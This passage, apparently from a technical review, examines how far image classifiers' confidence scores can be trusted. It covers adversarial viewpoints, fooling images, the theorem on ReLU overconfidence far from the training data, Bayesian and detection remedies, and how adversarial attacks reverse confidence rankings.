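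They also limited the camera's angle and distance so that people could still recognise the object. On 100 objects, random viewpoints within these limits fooled ResNet-50 54% of the time, compared with an error rate of about 19% on ordinary views. The 97% figure comes from different objects and a different network, but the gap between 54% and 97% suggests that a good part of the 97% is due to views outside such limits.

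The search did far better than chance. At the best viewpoint it found for each object, ResNet-50 mislabelled 98% of the generated pictures and 91% of the pictures of the actual object. ViT-B/16 mislabelled 92% and 88%. When the researchers filmed eight physical objects from around the predicted viewpoints, the classifier mislabelled seven of them in at least 81% of the frames. It always correctly labelled the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side.

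The published examples are consistent with moderate confidence, but there are too few to be conclusive. ResNet-50 labelled a generated picture of a school bus "harmonica" with 99.57% confidence. Real photographs from nearly the same viewpoint received the same label, but with 39% to 69% confidence. A pineapple seen from an unusual angle was labelled "plate" with 40% to 52% confidence.

Viewpoints that fooled ResNet-50 also fooled nine other networks between 60% and 90% of the time. Dong and colleagues used these viewpoints to build ImageNet-V, a public test set of 10,000 images. None of the 40 classifiers tested reached 50% accuracy on it, though most scored 70 to 80% on ordinary views of the same objects. Networks trained to resist small pixel changes did no better than the rest, so that kind of robustness doesn't carry over to changes in viewpoint.

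Training on viewpoints that fool a classifier seems to help if there are enough of them. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) alternate between finding new viewpoints that fool the current network and training on them. They report significant improvements for several classifiers, which they attribute to the variety of the viewpoints. A conference paper on the same method, *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), criticises ViewFool for finding too narrow a range of viewpoints.

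### Viewpoint in newer vision models

Many current systems reuse features from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images, often with captions. Features are the lists of numbers that such a network produces to represent an image. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured how much the features of nine foundation models change when the camera moves slightly. They sorted the most unstable viewpoints, about 3% of the total, into two groups.

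An accidental view hides the object's shape, as when a painting is seen exactly edge-on, while an out-of-distribution view shows the shape from an angle that is rare in the training data. The distinction matters because an error on an accidental view may not be evidence of a flaw in the model.

CLIP recognized objects less accurately from unusual views, especially views that hid the object's shape. When it had to match pictures of household objects to 103 categories, the right category was among its top five choices for 69% of stable views, 43% of out-of-distribution views (rare views that showed the shape) and 3% of accidental views (those that hid it). On frames from videos of real objects, its first choice was right for 79%, 68% and 48% of these views, respectively. An image-text model built on CLIP described a mattress seen from an unusual angle as a computer.

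The nine models agreed fairly well on which views were accidental but hardly at all on which were out-of-distribution. This makes sense if the object's geometry determines the first group and each model's training determines the second. Michalkiewicz and colleagues also predicted from the features alone whether a viewpoint was unstable, with 82 to 97% accuracy on rendered objects and 72 to 77% on real ones. A system could use such a prediction as a warning even when the label looks fine.

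Attackers can now work from a single photograph of an object instead of many. The program described in *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cuts out the object, uses a generative model to build a rough 3D version, turns and resizes it, and blends it back into the scene. It searches for pictures that match the correct description poorly. A separate network scores how natural each picture looks, because the search otherwise tends to produce distorted objects, which a model could understandably misread. On the resulting pictures, the recognition performance of two image-text models, OpenCLIP and BLIP-2, fell by 65 to 80%, and GPT-4o's performance at describing pictures and answering questions about them fell by almost half. Some distortion may remain, but Ruan and colleagues also reproduced such failures with physical objects.

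More recent studies mostly test skills other than naming objects. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven vision models. Each model received example pictures with the objects marked, and had to mark the same kinds of object seen from other angles. Its score was the overlap with the correct outline, with 1 being perfect. With examples from four angles, the best model, DINOv3, scored 0.81. With examples from only one angle and test views up to 90° away, it scored 0.77, while TIPS dropped from 0.67 to 0.46. Scores fell fastest over the first few degrees of rotation and then levelled off.

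Changes in viewpoint still caused problems for vision models in 2026. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tests whether image-text models can judge how far a task has progressed by comparing a picture with a demonstration. Most models, especially small and medium-sized ones, did substantially worse when the picture and the demonstration showed the scene from different viewpoints. Prompting the models to reason first brought only modest gains, even for strong models such as GPT-5. *PoseBench* (2026) examines how well the features of vision models capture an object's rotation, which none of the usual training methods teaches directly. It finds that some model families do much better than others on real photographs. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tests image-text models on eight rotation tasks, such as estimating the angle between two views, and uses five people as a reference.

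These studies measure accuracy or the quality of features. They don't repeat Alcorn and colleagues' comparison of Inception-v3's confidence on right and wrong answers, so it is unclear whether newer models are also less confident when they misclassify an object in an unusual pose.

### Repainting the object instead of turning it

A renderer can also help to make an object that a classifier mislabels from nearly every angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, left the shape alone and changed the texture. An ordinary adversarial picture often stops working when the camera moves, so they optimised the texture over many random views at once. Their method, expectation over transformation, maximises

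average of [ log P(target label) − λ · visible colour change ]

where the average runs over random poses, distances and lighting, and λ limits how different the object may look. Each step uses a fresh or partly reused batch of 40 renders.

As long as the pose is fixed, no edges move, and each pixel is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant. The renderer can therefore calculate exact gradients for how each texture value affects the image, which it couldn't do for a change of pose.

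Athalye and colleagues tried 20 random target labels on each of 10 objects. On average, Inception-v3 gave the repainted objects the target label in 83.4% of random poses and the right label in 1.1%. They then had two objects 3D-printed in colour and photographed each 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and labelled it correctly in two. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 and labelled it correctly in ten.

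## Why confidence can be high where the model has seen no data

A classifier learns from a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, but it labels every point in that space. Nguyen and colleagues based their leading explanation of fooling images on this. An ordinary classifier is a discriminative model, meaning that it learns only how probable each label is for a given picture. Its boundaries between classes divide up the whole space, including the parts that contain no training pictures. The region labelled "starfish" can therefore be far larger than the area that photographs of starfish occupy. A synthetic picture in this region may get a high confidence if it is far from any boundary, even though it is also far from any real starfish picture.

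### Modelling the pictures as well as the labels

Nguyen and colleagues also suggested a way to detect fooling images. A generative model learns to estimate p(x), the probability of the image itself. If fooling images have a very low p(x), a system could discount the classifier's confidence in them. This remained a suggestion because the generative models of 2014 didn't scale to images as large as ImageNet's.

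Four years later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether newer generative models give a low probability to unfamiliar pictures. They trained a model named Glow on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then ran it on photographs of house numbers. The usual measure is bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value using the model, so a lower number means a more probable picture. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46, while the house-number photographs averaged 2.39. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the house-number photographs were more probable under the model by about 3,300 bits per picture.

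A model trained on pictures of clothing also assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing, and models trained on faces and on ImageNet showed the same effect. Two other types of generative model behaved like Glow, and averaging five copies of Glow didn't help. The effect runs in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

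Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to simple statistics. House numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less around them, so they sit near the centre of the CIFAR-10 collection. For a simplified version of Glow, an approximate calculation predicts that images with these statistics will get a higher likelihood whatever the model's weights are. Greying the pictures, which moves every value towards the middle of the range, raised their likelihood further. Pictures of a single uniform value scored best of all, at 0.59 bits. Checking likelihood might therefore miss some fooling images, such as the almost entirely black ones that SPOOF produces, because they are nearly uniform too, but Nalisnick and colleagues didn't test fooling images.

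Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues later argued, in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), that a picture should be judged by whether its likelihood is typical of the training data, not by whether it is high. Suppose someone draws 3,072 numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The likeliest single list is all zeros, but it is very untypical, because the distance between a real draw and that list is almost always between 53 and 58. The paper's test compares a picture's likelihood with the likelihoods of the training pictures, so a value that is too high also counts against the picture. The test detected several of the collections that the simpler check had missed.

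*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that generative models assign misleadingly high likelihoods particularly to "simpler" images. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) concludes that likelihood is a poor way to detect unfamiliar images when they have many pixels, and recommends reducing the number of dimensions or comparing the likelihood with that from a much simpler model. An attacker who knows the generative model could also search for an image that both fools the classifier and passes the likelihood check.

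Even a reliable check wouldn't explain why the classifier is so confident about unfamiliar pictures. That confidence depends on how the logits behave away from the training pictures. Large class regions aren't enough to explain it, since a classifier could assign all the empty space to one class or another and still give low probabilities there.

### Making a picture brighter without limit

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks can be highly confident about inputs far from their training data. The theorem covers networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero, together with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling.

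Take a picture x, as a list of pixel values, and multiply every value by the same number α. For almost any x and any ε > 0, there is an α and a class k for which

probability of class k at αx ≥ 1 − ε

and this probability tends to 1 as α grows. The proof has four steps:

1. As in the tests by Sotoudeh and Thakur, the space of inputs divides into regions within which the logits are linear functions of the pixels. There are finitely many regions, because each corresponds to a pattern of which ReLUs pass their input on and which return zero. The regions are convex: a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it.
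2. As α grows, αx moves outwards along a ray. Once the ray has left a region, it can't come back, because the stretch in between would then have to lie inside the region as well. With finitely many regions to pass through, the ray must enter a last one and stay there forever.
3. In that last region, the logit of class i is α(vᵢ · x) + aᵢ, where vᵢ is a fixed list of weights, aᵢ is a constant and vᵢ · x is the weighted sum of the pixel values. The class with the largest weighted sum eventually takes the lead. Its gap over any rival j is α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x plus a constant, which grows in proportion to α.
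4. Softmax confidence depends only on these gaps, and it tends to 1 as all of them grow.

The word "almost" excludes the negligible share of directions in which two classes tie exactly. The theorem also assumes that no two classes have identical weights within a region. Hein and colleagues consider such a match hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap in the last region is 0.2α − 1. At α = 5 the gap is zero and the confidence is 50%. At α = 10 the gap is 1 and the confidence is 73%. At α = 50 the gap is 9 and the confidence is 99.99%. The confidence rises even though only the picture's brightness has changed and no training picture was close to it.

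The theorem helps explain why the maxout network of Goodfellow and colleagues confidently labelled extreme noise as digits. Maxout units also divide the space into linear regions, so the same argument applies to them. Large pixel values produce large logits, and usually large gaps between them.

A bigger network has the same problem. More layers produce more regions, as *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) points out, but the additional boundaries fall mostly where there is data to fit, and the outermost regions still extend forever.

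### Fixed temperatures and radial basis functions

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant T, which slows the gap's growth by the same factor but doesn't stop it. With T = 5, the gap in the example becomes 0.04α − 0.2. Confidence is then only 86% at α = 50, but it is back to 99.99% by α = 230. Any other fixed temperature only changes the α at which this happens. Rejecting answers below a confidence threshold doesn't help either, because these pictures get the highest confidence.

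Confidence doesn't have to behave like this. In a radial basis function network, the logit of class k is

fₖ(x) = sum over stored examples xₗ of wₖₗ · exp(−γ · distance(x, xₗ)²)

where wₖₗ is a weight and γ sets how quickly the influence of an example fades. Far from every stored example, all the exponentials are close to zero, so all the logits are too, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest stored example, and A the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. Every probability is within ε of 1/K if

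r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln( A / ln(1 + Kε) )

With ten classes, A = 10, γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.2 is enough to keep the confidence from exceeding 11%. So a softmax classifier can be unsure wherever it has no data, but Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that deep networks of this type are hard to train. Hein and colleagues call a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks a very important open problem.

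### Bringing the bright pictures back into range

The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum, so it doesn't directly apply to pictures that an image file could contain. Hein and colleagues checked how much of the effect remains with valid pictures. For each of four networks, they made 10,000 pictures of uniform noise and looked for the smallest α, starting from 1, at which confidence reached 99.9%. They always found one. They then lowered any value above the maximum to the maximum and counted how many pictures still had confidence above 95%.

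| Training pictures | Median α | Values pushed to the maximum at this α | Still above 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 33% | 98.7% |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 96% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 88% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 90% | 99.8% |

The third column follows from the second if the noise is spread evenly between zero and the maximum. On three of the networks, the result is typically a nearly white picture with scattered darker values, similar to what SPOOF produces when it starts from white. On MNIST, a modest increase in contrast was enough.

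The theorem doesn't predict the last column, because resetting the values takes the picture off the ray. Experiments separately showed that large areas of high confidence also exist among valid pictures, and that a search over brightness alone reliably led to them. The networks were small by current standards, and all of them used ReLUs.

### Networks to which the theorem doesn't apply

Gupta and colleagues found the vision transformer ViT-B/16 the easiest to fool of three ImageNet classifiers. It uses GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, and repeatedly applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a list of internal values and divides the result by the standard deviation.

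GELU on its own probably makes little difference. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce the curve x² between −3 and 3, and the outputs of 14 kept growing in both directions outside that range. A single GELU is close to a straight line for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones, but a network can grow in both directions if its units have input weights of both signs. In one network with 64 units, 34 had positive input weights and produced the growth for large positive inputs, while the other 30 had negative weights and produced it for large negative inputs. The output followed a nearly straight line on each side and was about 1,100 at both 200 and −200. These networks had one input and one output, so they are far simpler than an image classifier, but the mechanism is the one behind the theorem.

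Layer normalisation changes much more. Multiplying all the values in a list by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten, so the normalised list stays the same. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied networks with infinitely wide layers, trained until they stop improving. If such a network has layer normalisation anywhere, its output, averaged over random starting weights, has an upper limit that holds for every possible input. Without it, some training sets make this average grow without limit. Small real networks behaved as predicted. Beyond the data, their outputs continued in a straight line without normalisation and soon levelled off with it.

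The proof covers networks trained to predict numbers with a squared-error loss, not softmax classifiers. It also depends on how training works, since Ziomek and colleagues show that some sets of weights fit the training data perfectly and still give arbitrarily large outputs, even with layer normalisation. They don't claim that limited outputs are correct.

The design of a vision transformer limits its logits. In ViT-B/16, the last step before the logits is a layer normalisation of 768 values, and the normalised list always has a length of √768, or about 27.7. Apart from constants, the gap between two classes' logits therefore can't exceed 27.7 times the length of the difference between their weights, so making an image brighter can't push the confidence all the way to 1.

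But a limit on the gap can still allow near certainty. With a thousand classes, a gap of 11.5 between the top score and every other score gives a confidence of 99%. A trained classifier needs gaps of about this size to be confident about ordinary photographs, so the limit must be high enough to allow them, and a fooling image can then produce equally large gaps.

ResNet-50 does use ReLUs, but it was harder to fool with noise than ViT-B/16. Whether logits grow without limit outside the valid range evidently doesn't determine how easy a network is to fool inside it. Both networks were trained with a loss that doesn't constrain the logits away from the training pictures, and both use a softmax that only compares classes. Small effects from many pixels can then add up, and a search needs to find only one path to a confident answer, even if most pictures don't produce one.

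Gupta and colleagues suggest that ViT-B/16 classifies many noise images with high confidence. The speed of their searches is consistent with this, but a successful search shows only that such images can be found. Measuring how common they are would require counting them among random images, as Goodfellow and colleagues did for much smaller networks. None of these explanations shows why the transformer is easier to fool than the convolutional networks.

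### Confidence usually falls on unfamiliar pictures

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that a network's predictions often approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data, which seems to contradict the theorem. This constant is close to the best prediction that ignores the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that prediction is 10% for each class, so confidence falls. The pattern appeared across eight datasets, in both convolutional networks and transformers.

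Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two findings by saying they concern different settings. They argue that normalisation limits a network's internal values, that a softmax output can't exceed 1, and that in high dimensions a distant input may leave the network producing little more than its built-in constants. The point about softmax is weak, because a probability of 1 is the most extreme answer a classifier can give and is exactly what the theorem predicts.

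*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier was less confident on unfamiliar photographs but highly confident on extreme inputs. Its mean confidence was 97% on CIFAR-10 test images, 75% on photographs of scenes and 63% on house numbers, but 99% on noise with every value multiplied by 2,000.

The random poses also fit this pattern, since Inception-v3 was unsure of most of its errors but not all of them. Even when a model is less confident on average, there are many exceptions, and a search is designed to find them.

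### Treating the weights as uncertain

Ordinary training produces a single value for each weight, as if the data determined it exactly. A Bayesian method keeps a range of plausible values and averages the predictions over them. Where the data leaves the weights uncertain, the predictions of the plausible networks differ, so the average is less confident. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that for a two-class ReLU network, averaging over the last layer's weights alone is enough to have this effect.

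Let φ be the list of features that the last layer receives. Give its weights a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, a table of how much the weights vary and vary together. A standard approximation then replaces the logit μ · φ with

z = μ · φ / √(1 + (π/8) · φᵀΣφ)

where φᵀΣφ is the variance that the uncertain weights give to the logit. If the features become ten times as large, the top of the fraction grows tenfold, and so, before long, does the bottom. The ratio levels off instead of growing.

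With a single feature whose weight has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the confidence is 70% at a feature value of 1, 82.9% at 10 and 83.1% at 1,000. A fixed weight of 1 would already give 99.995% at a value of 10. The general limit on |z| is

length of μ / √( (π/8) · smallest variance of the weights in any direction )

How useful this is depends on the variance. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.1 instead of 1, the limit on the confidence would be above 99.9999%.

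Kristiadi and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which centres the distribution on the weights of an already trained network and takes its width from the curvature of the loss. With two classes, this doesn't change any of the predicted labels. It increased the time needed to label the CIFAR-10 test pictures from 1.2 seconds to 1.7, while a version that treated all the layers as uncertain took 151 seconds. The table gives mean confidence for classifiers with more than two classes, on noise multiplied by 2,000.

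| Training pictures | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Last layer uncertain | All layers uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| House numbers | 98.7% | 98.4% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

Temperature scaling did almost nothing, as the theorem implies. The last-layer method worked very well on three networks but failed completely on MNIST. Kristiadi and colleagues write that all their Bayesian methods perform well on such noise, which the MNIST result contradicts. They had also set the width of the distribution using unscaled uniform noise, so the test pictures weren't entirely new to the method. The proof covers only two classes, and they say that extending it isn't straightforward.

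The limit on z holds for every input because the algebra does not use distance from the training data. A limit low enough to prevent high confidence on fooling images would also reduce confidence on real photographs. This happened to some extent in the two-class tests, where mean confidence on ordinary MNIST digits fell from 99.9% to 79.4%. The method can distinguish a fooling image from a photograph only if their features differ. An uncertain last layer would therefore help little against the sparse fooling images of Kumano and colleagues, whose internal values come to resemble those of real pictures.

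Another common way to estimate uncertainty is to compare the answers of several networks. *Know Your Limits* (2020) proves that for ReLU classifiers, the scores it analyses, including those from groups of networks, approach fixed values as the input moves far from the data. If four out of five networks become certain of one class and the fifth of another, the average confidence in the first class approaches 80%. If all five become certain of the same class, it approaches 100%.

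The geometry of the ray can also help detection. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how single cells respond to interventions, adapts a theorem about networks that estimate how common an input's features were in training. As an input moves outwards through the last region of a ReLU network, its features move outwards too. Under mild conditions, their estimated density falls to zero, and so does the evidence behind the prediction. Like the limit on the last layer, this result depends on the features. A fooling image whose features lie among those of real photographs would still seem to have plenty of evidence behind it.

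## What a confidence score still tells you when inputs may be hostile

Suppose a hospital's scan classifier returns a label with a confidence of 0.97. Confidence is a good guide to whether the classifier has made an ordinary mistake, and a fair guide to whether the picture is unlike the training data, as it might be if someone uploaded the wrong file. If outsiders can submit pictures, somebody may also have altered this one to get a particular label, and confidence is worse than a coin toss at detecting a common kind of tampering.

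Separate groups of researchers study how to detect a classifier's mistakes and how to detect images unlike its training data, and their tests can conflict. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier for apes and bears that sees an ape of a breed missing from its training data. If it correctly answers "ape", a test for mistakes rewards a high confidence score, while a test for unfamiliar images may reward a low one.

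### Measuring how well a score separates two groups

Researchers mostly compare scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of another. For example, if a classifier gives three right answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with 0.7 and 0.5, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the order is mostly backwards.

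AUROC covers all thresholds, but a working system has to choose one. A second measure, the false-accept rate, is the share of foreign pictures that pass when the threshold is set to let through, say, 95% of familiar ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports a method that cut this rate from 34.7% to 4.3%.

### The baseline from 2016

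*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested about the simplest detector possible, which flags an answer as unreliable if its softmax confidence is low.

| Training pictures | Error rate on test pictures | AUROC, right against wrong answers | Mean confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 0.97 | 86% |
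| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 0.93 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |

The wrong answers had high confidence, but the right ones usually had higher confidence. Ranking answers by confidence was therefore useful, even though the scores were not reliable as probabilities.

Confidence scores gave similar results on pictures from outside the dataset. The CIFAR-10 network's scores separated its own test pictures from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. The MNIST network's scores separated its test pictures from typeface characters with an AUROC of 0.85 and from random noise with an AUROC of 0.90, even though its mean confidence was 92% on the characters and 91% on the noise.

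A confidence score with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms if mistakes are rare. The MNIST network made 169 mistakes on 10,000 digits. A threshold that caught 90% of the mistakes and flagged 10% of the correct answers would flag 152 mistakes and 983 correct answers.

### Confidence is hard to beat at finding ordinary mistakes

Ten years of attempts to improve on the softmax baseline have brought only small gains in detecting mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research fields on pictures that included corrupted photographs, unfamiliar subtypes and new classes, and found that plain softmax confidence did best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found no advanced score that consistently beat it on medical images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also describes the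 baseline as hard to beat for detecting foreign pictures, although the fall in the false-accept rate from 34.7% to 4.3% shows that large gains are possible there.

The latest comparison, Shin and Kim's *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), had a similar result. It tested 20 scores, including their own, on ImageNet networks under corruptions and natural changes in the pictures. Their score combines confidence with a distance, computed from the part of a picture's features that the main directions of variation don't explain. The distance is how far this part is from the same part of training pictures in the predicted class. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the AUROC rose from 0.8537 for confidence alone to 0.8545 for the combined score, and none of the other 18 scores beat confidence. On EfficientNet-B4, where confidence was a weaker guide, it rose from 0.8318 to 0.8406.

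Combining confidence with a distance measure can also make it worse at detecting mistakes. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network whose confidence detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.923. The distance between an image's features and the average for its predicted class reached only 0.822, and combining this distance with two confidence measures gave 0.881. This was a single training run with a simple distance, so it doesn't rule out better combinations.

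The choice of network can matter more than the choice of score. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, examined 523 ImageNet classifiers. One vision transformer was 99% accurate on the 47% of pictures where it was most confident. A version of EfficientNet-V2 couldn't reach 95% accuracy at any confidence threshold, because too many of its most confident answers were wrong. The EfficientNet model was still more accurate overall than another transformer that stayed above 95% on up to half of the pictures.

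### How an attack reverses the ranking

None of these tests included an attacker. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared confidence with a check on whether a prediction survives small changes to the picture. They make six altered copies: one rotated by 2°, one 10% brighter, one with 10% more contrast, and one each with faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. The classifier labels the original and every copy, and the consistency score is

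½ · (share of copies that keep the label) + ½ · (1 − average change in confidence)

If five of the six copies keep the label and the confidence changes by 0.1 on average, the score is 0.87.

The 42 runs attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), each run using 500 test pictures. The attack was not designed to evade the check. The table gives the AUROC for separating clean pictures from attacked ones at three perturbation budgets.

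| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Share of copies that keep the label | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Movement of the internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

An AUROC of 0.023 means that in a random pair of one clean and one attacked picture, the attacked picture has the higher confidence score about 98% of the time. A rule that accepts confident answers would favour the attacker's pictures. Even at the smallest budget, the attacked picture scores higher in 63% of pairs.

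Reversing the rule to reject the most confident answers would separate these two groups almost perfectly, but it would also reject the clear photographs that the network is most likely to label correctly. Whether the reversed rule works also depends on the attack, because an attacker who expects answers above 0.999 confidence to be rejected can use Carlini and Wagner's method to aim for 0.95.

The consistency score does better because blur and similar changes partly undo the attack. The choice of changes probably matters a great deal, since the slight crops, rotations and colour changes that Crawford and colleagues tried rarely undid a PGD attack. The best score in the table measures how far the network's internal features move when the picture changes, without using labels.

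Before running this test, Kalita and Singh predicted in writing that consistency would beat confidence under attack. It did in all 42 runs at every budget.

### Why the check helps less on clean pictures

On ordinary pictures, confidence was better than the consistency score at finding mistakes in every family of networks. For convolutional networks with a retrained last layer, confidence had an AUROC of 0.876 and the consistency score had 0.819. The corresponding figures were 0.891 and 0.855 for transformers, and 0.920 and 0.904 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

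The logits explain most of this. Suppose the top class leads its closest rival by a margin of 5. A small change to the picture can alter the label only if the top logit's fall and some rival's rise add up to at least 5. In general, a change of label requires

margin ≤ √2 · size of the change in the logits

where the size is the straight-line distance between the two lists of logits. Confidence already reflects the margin, so the check adds information only if the logits of wrong answers move further than those of right answers with the same margin. They hardly did. Among pictures with similar margins, the size of the movement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

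An attack breaks this pattern because it creates a wide margin that depends on fine detail in the pixels. Noisy photographs also do this, but to a lesser degree. On four kinds of noise, the networks' mean confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.38 on average, and the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. But a detector that combined consistency with confidence kept a substantial gain on noise only if its training examples included other kinds of noise.

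The check runs the network seven times per picture instead of once, which made it 8 to 15 times slower in practice. On clean pictures, averaging the confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies was a better use of extra runs, raising the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 for the networks trained on CIFAR-10.

### Attackers who know about the check

A fair test of a detector assumes that the attacker knows how it works and tries to get past it. Kalita and Singh therefore ran a second attack on four of the networks. It maximises

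loss on the true label − λ · instability

where instability measures how much the six altered copies disagree with the attacked picture, in label and in confidence. The number λ sets how much the attacker cares about passing the check. JPEG compression has no useful gradient, so the attack treats it as if it left the picture unchanged when it computes gradients.

| Budget | λ | Attacks that change the label | AUROC, clean against attacked pictures |
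|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

At λ = 5, the detector fails completely because the attacked pictures are more stable than clean ones. But more than nine in ten of the attacked pictures keep their label, so they do no harm. The results at λ = 1 are more worrying, because most attacks still succeed and the detector is only moderately better than guessing.

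The AUROC in the table covers both harmless and harmful attacks. On the attacked pictures alone, the consistency score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87 at every λ, so the successful attacks remained comparatively unstable. Users most need to know what share of attacks both change the label and pass a given threshold, but that can't be calculated from these two columns.

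Kalita and Singh do not claim robustness, since they tried only one objective with 20 steps. The failures of earlier detectors support their caution. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detectors by writing a new loss function for each. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more defences, whose designers had already tried to test them against informed attackers.

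An attacker can usually compute or approximate the gradient of a detector's score, as with a logit. The attacker can then add that score to the objective and search for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. Good results against a fixed attack are therefore weak evidence that a detector will stop an attacker who can adapt.

### Errors that turn up and errors that someone selects

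A search that maximises a classifier's confidence returns images with high confidence because it discards the rest. Errors found by chance aren't selected this way. For example, Inception-v3's errors on randomly posed objects had a median confidence of only 0.21.

For each object, the classifier was wrong with a confidence of 0.9 or more in at least one of about every 2,200 random poses. Someone who sees the object once, in a random pose, probably won't encounter such an error, but an attacker who can render 10,000 random poses has about a 99% chance of finding one. If an attacker draws 1,000 wrong answers at random and keeps the most confident, its confidence will typically be at about the 99.93rd percentile of all wrong answers. The median confidence of wrong answers therefore hardly matters to this attacker. A search that follows gradients needs far fewer tries.

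On 10,000 ordinary test pictures, Gogulapati's network made 708 mistakes, and only eight of them were among its 5,000 most confident answers. When mistakes are accidental, accepting only the more confident half of the answers leaves an error rate of 0.16%. But an attacker can send only pictures that the network confidently gets wrong.

A confidence threshold is useful against accidental errors, but if an attacker can search for inputs that fool the classifier, it mainly sets how confident the error has to be. Even without an attacker, a program that looks through a million pictures and returns the one with the highest score for "starfish" selects for confident errors.

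Confidence can mislead even when nobody designed the input to fool the network. Kalita and Singh found that on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, confidence was still usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but its AUROC was 0.835, down from 0.920 on clean pictures. Confidence can also be very high on pictures unlike those in the training data.

### Why better calibration doesn't help

Calibration and ranking are different properties. Galil and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that predict stock prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and its confidence is always 0.95, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Its calibration is poor, yet an investor who acts only on answers with 0.6 confidence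 never loses money.

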